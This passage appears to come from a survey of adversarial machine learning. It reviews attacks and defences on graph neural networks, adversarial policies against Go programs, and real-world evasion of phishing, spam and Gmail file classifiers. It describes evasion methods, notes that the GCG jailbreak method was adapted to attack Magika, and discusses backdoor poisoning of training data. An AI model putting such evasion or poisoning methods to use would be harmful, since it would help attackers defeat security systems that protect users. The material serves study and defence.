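*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) introduced Nettack, an attack designed to make a network misclassify one chosen node. Nettack first trains a GCN without the nonlinear function, which makes it fast to calculate exactly how much each possible change to the graph would help the attack. It makes the best change, recalculates, and repeats until it has used up its budget of changes. The researchers then train the real network on the altered graph, which makes this a poisoning attack. Poisoning suits the task because the network learns from the same graph on which it makes predictions.

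They tested Nettack on two citation graphs, Cora and Citeseer, and on a graph of links between political blogs. The budget was the target's number of edges plus two. The share of target nodes that a GCN classified correctly was:

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Political blogs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| Random edges to nodes of other classes | 61% | 60% | 36% |
| FGSM, adapted to graphs | 3% | 7% | 41% |
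| Nettack, changing the target directly | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| Nettack, changing only five of the target's neighbours | 67% | 62% | 86% |

The attack in the last row has no counterpart in the standard image test. The attacker never modifies the target node, yet about a quarter of the correct classifications on Cora become wrong. Zügner and colleagues compare this to a fraudster who hijacks a few accounts to mislead a model about another account.

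They attribute FGSM's weaker results to the fact that an edge is either present or absent. A gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change, and adding a whole edge is a large one. For some edges, the gradient even had the wrong sign. FGSM did almost as well as Nettack on the two citation graphs and fell far behind only on the blog graph, where adding random edges worked better than FGSM.

Nobody can check a graph of thousands of nodes by eye, so Zügner and colleagues replaced visual similarity with two statistical rules. The distribution of edges per node must stay nearly the same, and the attacker may add a word to a paper only if it often appears alongside the paper's existing words. Without the second rule, the attack added words such as "david" to papers on neural networks. The attack still worked under both rules. But the first rule applies to the graph as a whole, and the budget let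 the attacker double a target's number of edges, which someone looking at that node alone might well notice.

A year later, Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, introduced Metattack, which lowers a network's accuracy on the whole graph. The attacker's problem is

maximise over G′ the loss of the network with parameters θ\*, where θ\* are the parameters that result from training on G′

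Every change to the graph G′ also changes the trained parameters, so the attacker would in principle have to retrain the network to evaluate each option. There are too many options to try them all. A graph of 2,810 nodes, the size of the Cora graph in the same researchers' earlier work, has about 3.9 million pairs of nodes, and there are about 8 × 10³⁰ ways to choose five of them. Metattack instead trains a simplified network and backpropagates through every training step to estimate how the final loss would respond to a change in each possible edge. It reverses the gradient's sign for existing edges, because the attacker can only remove those. Then it makes the highest-scoring change and repeats the procedure.

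Small changes to the graph could make a graph convolutional network less accurate than a simple classifier that ignores the edges. The attacker did not need to know the target network's design or parameters.

### Graph defences under adaptive attacks

In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) sorted 49 defences into categories and, before running any experiments, chose seven to test, usually the most cited in each category. Almost none of the papers that proposed the defences had used an adaptive attack. Most had used a transfer attack, making adversarial graphs on an undefended GCN and reusing them on the defended network.

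Many of the defences look for a property that separates adversarial edges from genuine ones. Jaccard-GCN, for example, deletes edges between papers that have few words in common, because earlier attacks tended to add such edges. An attacker who knows this can search only among edges that the filter will keep. The researchers built a first working attack on Jaccard-GCN in about half an hour.

The researchers spent about three days on SVD-GCN, a defense that keeps only the broad patterns in the graph's table of connections and discards the finer detail. Nettack wastes much of its budget on edges that disappear in this step. The researchers' attack estimates how much of each possible edge would survive and concentrates on edges that would remain largely intact. On Cora, changes amounting to 2% of the graph's edges reduced the defended network's accuracy to below 24%.

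Mujkanovic and colleagues compared defences across a range of attack budgets by plotting accuracy against budget and measuring the area under the curve. For attacks on the whole graph, they counted only the area above the accuracy of a network that ignores the edges, since below that accuracy a defender would do better to discard the graph. The adaptive attacks reduced this measure by 40% on average compared with the non-adaptive ones. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others made little difference.

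As with images, a graph defence that stops existing attacks often fails against an attack designed for it. Image classifiers usually lose some ordinary accuracy when researchers make them more robust, but among these graph defences, the more accurate ones were also more robust. The two results aren't fully comparable, because the researchers left out defences based on adversarial training, which produced most of the evidence for a trade-off on images.

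Mujkanovic and colleagues used only Cora and Citeseer for their main experiments, which they describe as the two most widely used datasets in this literature. Results differed even between these two, as GRAND, which trains a network on randomly altered features, was a good choice on Citeseer but weaker on Cora. Since researchers had developed most of the defences on these two graphs, the team asked whether robustness might be even worse on others, and left the question open.

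### Cora, Citeseer and larger graphs

Different versions of a dataset can share a name. Zügner and colleagues' version of Cora has 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges, while another common version has 2,708 nodes and 5,069 edges. Both are tiny compared with a social network, and their nodes have few neighbours. Researchers often justify work on graph attacks by pointing to spammers and fraudsters, but attacks on Cora change the predicted topic of an old scientific paper, which would gain spammers and fraudsters little.

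Researchers use small graphs partly because the attacks need a lot of memory and computing time. A GCN attack based on PGD gives every pair of nodes a probability of being changed and adjusts all the probabilities at once. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs, while a graph with 169,343 nodes has about 14.3 billion. Nettack doesn't store a probability for every pair, but the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) reports that it is also too slow for large graphs.

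Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, developed PR-BCD, an attack that needs less computing power because it considers only a random subset of the pairs at a time. They also proposed a defence that replaces the average over neighbours with an approximate median. In the example above, the median counts after the attack are 2 neural-network words and 1 theory word, so the new citation doesn't change the label. In one test on Papers100M, a citation graph of more than 100 million papers, a version of this defence lowered the attacker's success rate from around 90% to 30%. Mujkanovic and colleagues later tested a related version on the small graphs and found it less robust than originally reported, though it kept some of its advantage.

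The *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (2021) is an attempt to do for graphs what RobustBench does for images. It provides graphs of several sizes, fixed rules for attackers and defenders, and public rankings. But Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that it uses only transfer attacks, so a high ranking is weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who knows the defence.

The broadest test so far is more recent. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, ran about 453,000 experiments with seven attacks on six graphs. Two of the graphs, Chameleon and Squirrel, are networks of Wikipedia pages in which linked pages often have different labels. In the other small graphs, linked nodes usually share a label. When the attacker could change a single edge after training, two of the attacks made a GCN misclassify these shares of the targets:

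| Graph | Nodes | Edges per node | Nettack | One-step gradient attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 2,708 | 1.9 | 29.6% | 27.9% |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 1.1 | 28.1% | 25.5% |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 2.2 | 33.7% | 35.6% |
| Chameleon | 2,277 | 15.9 | 3.1% | 62.4% |
| Squirrel | 5,201 | 41.7 | 1.9% | 62.4% |
| ogb-arxiv | 169,343 | 6.9 | Did not finish | Did not finish |

Nettack and the simpler gradient attack look about equally strong on the three citation graphs. On the Wikipedia graphs, Nettack almost never succeeds, while the gradient attack succeeds most of the time. A researcher who used Nettack to test a defence on Squirrel could easily conclude that the defence worked, when the attack would have failed without it. The Wikipedia graphs have many more edges per node, so the difference in labels may not be the only cause.

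Only three of the seven attacks finished on ogb-arxiv within the 120-hour limit, and Ngo and colleagues note that companies would still consider this graph small. The best of the three, SGA, looks only at the part of the graph around the target. With five changes, it caused errors on 59% of targets for a GCN and 71% for GraphSAGE, another common design, so the basic vulnerability persists on larger graphs. There is much less evidence about defences at that size. Both ogb-arxiv and Papers100M are also citation graphs.

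Defences can vary just as much from one graph to another. On the three citation graphs, GNNGuard, which removes or weakens edges between dissimilar nodes, was the best defence in the comparison. With one edge changed after training, attacks succeeded on only about 5% of targets on average. On Chameleon, the success rate of all the attacks fell to zero, but only because GNNGuard removed every edge and the network no longer used the graph.

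The 5% figure also reflects weak attacks. Ngo and colleagues deliberately left out fully adaptive attacks because, they argued, real attackers seldom know the defence. Their own crude attack, which uses no gradients and picks nodes by their features and number of edges, was the most successful in 19 of 45 tests on defended networks. The more elaborate attacks were probably too specialised to the undefended networks on which researchers optimised them. Mujkanovic and colleagues, who used adaptive attacks, found GNNGuard easier to defeat, particularly by deleting edges.

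Ngo and colleagues also question how researchers choose which nodes to attack. Most researchers follow Zügner and colleagues and pick the ten nodes that the network classifies with the most confidence, the ten it classifies with the least, and twenty at random. Few nodes in a small citation graph have many edges, so few of these appear in such a sample. When Ngo and colleagues deliberately included the nodes with the most edges, attacks on undefended networks succeeded on only 5% to 28% of those nodes.

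In the experiments of Zügner and colleagues, by contrast, only 5% of targets with at least 100 edges survived the attack. The attack budgets explain much of the difference. Zügner and colleagues allowed more changes for nodes with more edges, while Ngo and colleagues allowed one to five changes for every node. Five fake links are a large change for a paper with three citations but a very small one for an account with 500 friends. Which budget is more realistic depends on how much money or effort an attacker needs to create a fake link, which a citation graph doesn't show.

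### Attacks on the screens of video games

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to choose actions that earn a reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. In the Atari games that researchers often use, the agent observes the picture on the screen, so attack methods for images apply almost unchanged.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang and colleagues (2017) used FGSM to attack agents trained with three different algorithms to play four Atari games. All the agents were vulnerable, and in many cases an L-infinity budget of 0.001 cut an agent's score by half or more. That budget is about a quarter of one brightness level, which is too small for an ordinary image file to record, so an attacker would have to change the numbers inside the agent's software rather than the image on the screen.

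Games do add time to the image setting. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017), the attacker perturbed the Pong screen only at certain moments, chosen using the agent's own estimate of how well it was doing. This was more efficient than perturbing every frame, but the attack on each chosen frame was still FGSM with a pixel budget.

### Adversarial policies

An opponent in a game normally can't edit what the other player sees. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) therefore asked whether an opponent could cause errors just by the way it acts. They used simulated humanoid robots that compete one-on-one. The victims had learned by playing against copies of themselves (self-play), which should prepare an agent for a capable opponent. The researchers kept each victim fixed and trained a new opponent to beat it.

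The resulting adversarial policies won reliably through movements that looked random and uncoordinated, not by playing the game well. The victim's observations were genuine but unlike those in its training, and its network's activations differed substantially from those in a normal match. Further training protected a victim against one adversary, but the researchers could then train another that beat it.

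Gleave and colleagues found that the attack worked better when the victim observed more numbers, which resembles the argument that many small changes to an image add up. But *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that agents remain vulnerable even when they observe only a few numbers that describe the situation completely. A large input may make agents more vulnerable, but they can be vulnerable without one.

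### A Go program that beats professionals and loses to a beginner's strategy

The simulated robots were not especially skilled, so better training might have removed their weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this possibility on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. The program also searches ahead before each move, and the amount of search is measured in visits.

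The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters. It started as a random network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Since a random player would lose every game against the full program, the researchers began with early, weak versions of KataGo and switched to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

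The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points under a scoring rule for computer Go. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing while the result was still open, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

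They trained a second adversary against this corrected version, and it found a serious weakness. It leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. The adversary's win rates against the ordinary version of KataGo were:

| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
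| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on a good home computer, so search helps but is too slow to be a practical defence.

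The same adversary that beats KataGo loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats, so no single ranking by strength can describe all three. KataGo's strong average performance did not ensure strong worst-case performance, even in a game where every opponent is trying to win. Training the adversary took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, a large amount for most attackers. But a Go expert on the team then learned the strategy from the adversary's game records and, without any help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

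Human players also used the attack against other systems more successfully than the adversary program did. The adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, because it kept predicting KataGo's replies. People have since used the ring strategy to beat both programs and two others. The adversary's low win rates therefore understated how widely other programs shared the weakness.

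A test that limits changes to an input by a distance such as ε could not have found this weakness, because there is no original input to measure from and nothing about the winning positions is small or hidden. Wang and colleagues contrast their attack, in which the rules of Go limit the attacker, with one that adds two stones to a position to make KataGo play badly. They point out that an opponent who could place extra stones would have easier ways to win.

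### Three attempts to defend Go programs

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, expected Go to be an easy case for defenders because the programs play far better than people, the attacker has few legal moves, and a defence doesn't have to sacrifice normal play. They had no ε to work with, so they defined robustness in three other ways. An opponent shouldn't be able to make the program commit losing blunders that a person would avoid. Training a successful adversary should require a lot of computing power. Extra search should help the program overcome its weaknesses.

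For the first defence, already in use since December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions typical of the ring attack. This made KataGo nearly immune to the original adversary. The second defence ran for nine rounds, each training KataGo against the latest adversary and then the adversary against the new KataGo. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

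The researchers then attacked each defended program with newly trained adversaries:

| Defence | Adversary | Search by the defended program | Adversary's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training on known positions (December 2023) | New attack without a ring | 512 visits | 91% |
| Training on known positions (May 2024) | Ring attack | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The last adversary in the series | 65,536 visits | 42% |
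| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained ring attack | 512 visits | 81% |
| The same | The same | 4,096 visits | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 visits | 78% |

The attack without a ring makes KataGo give away two stones for nothing, because a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. Training on rings gave no protection against this attack and, more surprisingly, only limited protection against other rings. The new ring attacks differ in the size of the ring and the stones inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human player, but a program that had learned to handle one version often failed on the next.

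After nine rounds of training, the program almost always beat the separately trained adversary once it searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which the original KataGo had lost 97.3% of games. The defence still failed against the last adversary in the series, which took 26% as much computing power to train as the program it beat.

The amount of computation needed to find attacks helps explain why adversarial training gives more lasting protection on images than in Go. On images, PGD is fast enough to generate new attacks for every training batch. In Go, training one adversary can take hundreds or thousands of days on a graphics processor. In the nine-round experiment, the attacks used 18 times as much computing power as the defence, but the program was exposed to only a handful of different strategies. Tseng and colleagues think that a large and varied enough collection of attacks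 might eventually make a Go program robust.

The vision transformer result rules out one popular explanation, that convolutional networks fail because they process the board in small patches. Self-play remains a likely cause, since a program that plays only against copies of itself may never encounter the large rings that would expose its mistake. The researchers don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

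Later work has looked for ways to find weaknesses with less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations in which an agent plays badly and keeps a varied collection of them. It trains no adversary and uses no gradients, so it avoids the most computationally demanding part of the Go experiments. Whether training on such a collection would protect an agent in situations outside it is a separate question. The Go defences failed to provide that kind of protection.

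### When the attacker is a teammate

Adversarial policies need further limits in cooperative games, where both players share a reward, because an adversary can lower its partner's score by not playing. In a coin-collecting game in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), every agent scored zero against an ordinary adversarial policy because the adversary collected nothing. That score is not evidence of a weakness in the agent, since no partner could have done better.

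A perturbation budget solves the same problem for images by ruling out changes that would make a different answer correct. The 2025 work instead requires the adversary to play in a way that would suit at least one possible partner. Under this rule, the attack found a real fault in an agent for Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. The agent played as if the two would always pass each other clockwise. When its partner played as if they would pass the other way, each waited for the other to move, and neither could continue cooking.

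## Evidence from deployed systems and practitioners

Apart from the online Go games, almost all the experiments described so far attacked models that researchers ran themselves. Of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, 63% reported tests on images and only 20% reported experiments on a real system. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) noted that it was still unclear how the standard test, accuracy on altered test inputs, applied to deployed vision models or to other domains.

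### Incident reports and a phishing detector

In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two reports with the keyword "evasion" and six with "adversarial machine learning". Two years earlier, the consulting firm Gartner had predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. But a keyword search is a crude test, because someone has to notice an attack, work out its cause and report it, and a successful evasion can look just like an ordinary mistake by the model.

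Apruzzese and colleagues asked a security company for data from its phishing detector. A phishing page imitates a well-known website to steal passwords or other private data. The detector uses several image classifiers to check a page's logo, general appearance and input forms, then computes a confidence score. If the score is inconclusive, an analyst looks at the page.

In July 2022 the phishing detector processed hundreds of thousands of inputs. The researchers looked only at the 40 domains that phishers imitated most, for which the detector was uncertain about 9,174 pages. They inspected 4,600 of these to find 100 possible adversarial examples. The other 4,500 were unlike the training data for other reasons, such as a site's new logo. At the same rate, all 9,174 would contain about 200 possible adversarial examples.

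The 100 pages used these tactics:

| Tactic | Pages |
| --- | --- |
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Background patterns | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The numbers add up to 147 because some pages combined tactics. Blurring, cropping and stretching stop software from reading the text in a logo, and phishers have used them for decades. None of the tactics requires a gradient, and many would break the rules of an image benchmark. Removing a logo, for instance, changes pixels by far more than a limit of 8/255 allows.

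When Apruzzese and colleagues presented their work in 2023, they answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)." They say they can't be certain that no attacker did, because an educated guess and an optimised attack can produce similar pages. They would have to ask the attacker to be completely sure.

The sample is also limited to pages that left the detector uncertain. The detector would have confidently labeled a fully successful adversarial example "harmless", so no analyst would have seen it. Simple tactics are clearly common, but the pages that the detector accepted could contain more sophisticated ones.

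A phishing page that gets past the detector still has to deceive a person. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, showed 126 people screenshots of real pages that had evaded a commercial detector, without mentioning phishing. Some pages fooled most participants, even IT experts, while most people easily recognised others. Most of the pages the company supplied were poor imitations. A page's resemblance to the genuine site matters to the victim, but a perturbation budget measures how much the phisher changed an earlier version of the page. The two phishing studies share three authors, so they are not fully independent evidence.

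Some phishing campaigns evade detectors by hiding their content from them. Help Net Security's *PhishLumos* (2026) describes a system that finds these campaigns by looking for web addresses that share infrastructure. Across 103 real campaigns, the median share of a campaign's addresses it found was 100%, typically eight days before experts confirmed them. It wrongly flagged one of 1,000 harmless addresses.

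In a six-month field study that started from 600 difficult addresses, the system's rules led to 192,407 more, and at least one security scanner later flagged 92% of those. The system works poorly when attackers don't reuse infrastructure. Because the researchers chose difficult cases on purpose, the study doesn't estimate how common hidden content is. But where phishers hide content, making an image classifier robust to small pixel changes won't help.

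Claims about real attackers often rely on the same evidence. In 2026, elShehaby and Matrawy wrote that there was no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector. They cited Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so their statement repeats the earlier finding without confirming it with newer data.

### The 2021 anti-phishing contest

Contests also show how skilled people attack a detector they can't see inside. In the phishing track of the 2021 Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC), contestants received ten phishing pages and had to edit the HTML without changing how the pages looked. Seven detectors gave each page a probability of being phishing, and a probability below 0.1 counted as an evasion. The organisers ranked teams by how many evasions they achieved and how few queries they made.

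Four teams achieved all 70 possible evasions, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the teams in first and third place relied only on their knowledge of web pages and phishing. The fourth team probably automated much of its attack.

The two winners, from the security company Kaspersky, used the fewest queries but may have spent the most time. They made their last submission on day 42, whereas the third-place contestant, who worked alone, finished on day 12. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that query counts, the usual measure of attacker effort in research on black-box attacks, leave out human time and skill. The 42 days probably exaggerate the winners' effort, though, because they deliberately waited to see how other teams did.

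The scoring rule also affected the winners' choice of method. They had planned to build copies of the detectors, a common black-box technique that needs many queries, but dropped this plan after seeing that the leading team had made only a few hundred queries. An attacker who could query freely might have built the copies, so the contest is weak evidence that experts prefer manual methods.

The task was also somewhat easier than attacking a full commercial system. Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, describes the ten pages as synthetic. CUJO AI, the security company that supplied the detector, explains in *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) that HTML is easier to modify than malicious programs, which made the contest open to more people. The detectors were trained only on static HTML, the code as written, which may have made them easier to evade with pages that build their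 content in the browser.

According to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* (2022), the organisers made the phishing track harder in 2022, added a face-recognition track and allowed "unlimited" queries. In *Evading Anti-Phishing Models*, Gao, Ampel and Samtani describe taking part that year, again by manipulating the phishing pages' source code.

### Four layers of spam defence at Facebook

A benchmark normally tests one model, but a deployed model is usually part of a larger system. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company Meta, describe four layers that a spammer must get past on Facebook:

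1. The automation layer looks for bots and scripts, which stops attacks that send many queries in a short time.
2. The access layer looks for fake accounts, stolen accounts and other illegitimate ways of getting permission to post.
3. The activity layer looks for behaviour unlike that of ordinary users, such as acting unusually fast.
4. The application layer examines the content itself, for example for nudity or hate speech.

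Facebook filters spam in layers, and the deep-learning models that research papers usually attack are in the last one. Blocked spammers typically can't tell which layer caught them. Facebook may ban the user, remove the post, ask for proof that the user is human, or wait before acting, and the same post can get different responses at different times. Query-based black-box attacks need clearer feedback than this.

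Suppose an altered image fools the content classifier 90% of the time, but the earlier layers stop 95% of a spammer's attempts. Then only 4.5% of attempts succeed. A defence that halves the classifier's error rate under attack would reduce this to 2.25%. Halving the share of attempts that reach the classifier would have the same effect, and may be easier and require no work on adversarial examples.

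The case study describes the layers but doesn't report how often spammers get past each one, so it can't show how well the whole system works. Having several components doesn't guarantee that it works well, since the phishing detector also had several and still made errors on blurred logos.

Attackers can succeed even when every component works as intended. In one experiment that Apruzzese and colleagues discuss, real autonomous cars stopped for flat "phantom" figures of people. The developers had tuned the cars to give priority to human outlines, so stopping was the response they wanted and would not count as an error in a test of robust accuracy.

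### What practitioners say about access

Whether an attack is possible depends on what outsiders can see and change. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compares the assumptions in research papers with the answers of 271 people who work directly with AI models or their data. The anonymous survey ran from April to July 2023 and had 43 questions, including some on whether third parties could access the training data, submit inputs, see outputs or obtain the model. About half the participants had models in production.

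The most common arrangement, in 32.8% of cases, let third parties submit inputs and see the results. Another 25.1% gave them no access. The conditions for a white-box evasion attack existed in 4.1% of cases, or about 11 participants, and those for a black-box attack in 34.6%. Most published figures for robust accuracy are therefore based on access that few of these systems offered.

Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries that systems allow with the number that 11 published black-box attacks needed:

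| Queries | Participants whose systems allow this many | Published attacks that need this many |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | – |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

They conclude that researchers concentrate on a range that is rare in practice. This slightly overstates the mismatch, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works wherever outsiders can make more than that, which was true of 24.1% of participants. An attack that needs only a few dozen queries could work against at most 44.4% of participants.

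The gap is larger for attacks on training data. Of 32 papers on backdoors, 20 altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. Only 6.6% of participants said that third parties could access their training data, and only 4.7% allowed the access to both training data and inputs that the usual backdoor attack requires.

However, attackers have indirect routes. Many participants took some of their training data from public sources, where an attacker could plant altered examples but would rarely control the whole source. Almost half (48.1%) fine-tuned third-party models, which could already contain a backdoor.

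The survey also compares research datasets with the data that companies use, which few studies do. Just over half the participants worked with 10 to 1,000 features per input. For 9.6%, the data had roughly the dimensions of MNIST, while data resembling ImageNet was uncommon. Another 9.6% worked with data that had 10 to 100 features and between 100,000 and 100 million training examples, and Grosse and colleagues name no research dataset of that shape.

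They consider research datasets a fair match for practice overall, but the two match only in size. A customer record with 784 fields has as many values as an MNIST digit, but those values are ages and incomes rather than the black-and-white pixels that make MNIST easy to defend.

The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts, social media and online groups rather than by random sampling, and about three quarters worked for companies with headquarters in Europe or North America. The stated margin of error, about 6 percentage points, doesn't account for this. The answers also record what participants believe about their systems, and someone who thinks outsiders can't obtain a model may be wrong. Grosse and colleagues accept that the real threat may be greater than the survey suggests.

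Beliefs are even weaker evidence about whether a threat matters. In a 2020 survey of 28 companies that Apruzzese and colleagues cite, most participants didn't know how to respond to questions about attacks on machine learning, so their lack of concern is weak evidence about the risk. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, deserves more weight because he gave reasons. He argued that plenty of more common attacks already get past detection, and that the expensive part of cybercrime is building a tool that produces varied attacks without recognisable traces, not optimising an adversarial example.

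### Gmail's file classifier

The clearest recent evidence that a research attack can work on a deployed system comes from Google. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) tested Magika, a neural network that Gmail uses to identify a file's type and send the file to a suitable malware scanner. Google had released Magika publicly with the same parameters as the version in Gmail, so an attacker had white-box access to one part of an otherwise closed system.

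| Target | Bytes changed | Files given the wrong type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public model, ignoring whether the file still works | 5 | 90% |
| Public model, keeping the file format valid | 13 | 90% |
| Retrained private copy, attacked through one similar model | 10 | 35% |
| Private model with the new defence, attacked through 512 similar models | 50 | 20% |

The results in the second row cover seven common file types, including PDF and Word documents. The altered files remained valid, a requirement that many malware experiments ignored. The attack was adapted from GCG, the method behind many language-model jailbreaks, so a technique from research on text also worked on program files and documents.

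These percentages measure how often Magika misidentified a file, not how often malware got through Gmail. The researchers report a single demonstration against the complete system, in which a malicious PDF reached another of their accounts. They had to change the PDF further to get it past other checks, and they had chosen one that popular antivirus scanners already didn't detect. The success rate against the whole system could be much lower than 90%.

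Adversarial training helped against small changes, but almost every attack succeeded once the attacker changed more bytes than the training had covered. The PGD-trained MNIST network had failed similarly just beyond the perturbation limit used in its training. Training against 10-byte changes also reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15-byte changes reduced it to below 90%.

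Google instead deployed a defence that scrambles the input with a secret key before it reaches the network, using one round of a standard encryption method. This adds less than a microsecond per file. It defends against transfer attacks, but an attacker who obtained the private model could still succeed. Large numbers of random changes can also cause errors. Nasr and colleagues accept that counting changed bytes doesn't fully capture an attacker's effort, since malware can be changed extensively and still do its damage. They aimed only to stop Magika from being the weakest part of the system, and didn't claim to have solved the problem.

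The researchers needed Google's cooperation to run the test, and they published it once the company had a fix. Companies have less reason to publish attacks they can't yet stop, so the published cases may make deployed systems look easier to repair than they are. The experiment provides no evidence that criminals had used such an attack on Gmail.

### Commercial image services

Commercial image-recognition services are closer to the standard benchmarks because customers upload a picture and receive labels. Studies of black-box attacks have reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. In the workshop paper *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, Wu, Rowlands and Wahlstrom (2025) ran such attacks directly on cloud services instead of on local models and found them less effective than research papers had suggested. They attribute the difference to common mistakes that make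 the attacks appear more efficient.

If they are right, even moving from a local image classifier to a commercial one can weaken a finding. The data are still images, but the attacker no longer controls the test and often sees scores for only a few top classes, a case that almost none of the attacks in Suya and colleagues' review addressed. Less effective attacks can still do harm, however, and one workshop paper can't establish how large the difference is across services.

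The difficulty in a transfer attack is imitating the target model, since a company's training images are normally secret. In the Magika experiments, keeping the retrained parameters private reduced the attack's success rate from about 90% to 35% for the same number of changed bytes, but the attackers recovered much of that loss by training more substitute models. They had data similar to Google's, an advantage that someone attacking an unfamiliar image service may lack.

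### Worst cases and ordinary attacks

Many researchers would reply that a security test should cover the worst case and needn't resemble the attacks people use today. Attackers may improve, and a defence that depends on them not knowing the model can fail as soon as someone leaks or publishes it. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers may reasonably assume an attacker with perfect knowledge. They disagree about priorities, because companies have limited money and must deal with common threats first.

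Magika supports the case for worst-case testing because white-box access, though rare in the survey, was available for this component of one of the world's largest email services. The experiments on fine-tuned speech recognisers also showed that a public base model was enough to attack private models built on it.

Rare attacks can also justify a defence if they do enough damage. Suppose adversarial training raises the error rate on ordinary files by 2 percentage points, as it did for Magika at 10 bytes, and lowers the error rate under attack by 50 points (an invented figure). If all errors are equally damaging, the defence is worthwhile under Goodfellow's comparison of expected error rates only when attackers supply more than about 3.8% of files. If an error under attack does 100 times as much damage as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 0.04%.

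The worst-case argument is weaker as a defence of the benchmarks' perturbation budgets. A model that withstands the strongest attack within a budget also withstands weaker attacks within it, but a phisher who deletes a logo makes a change that falls outside an 8/255 budget and so goes untested. Researchers can also assume a highly capable attacker when they study phishing pages, malware or network traffic, so the assumption is no reason to focus on small changes to photographs.
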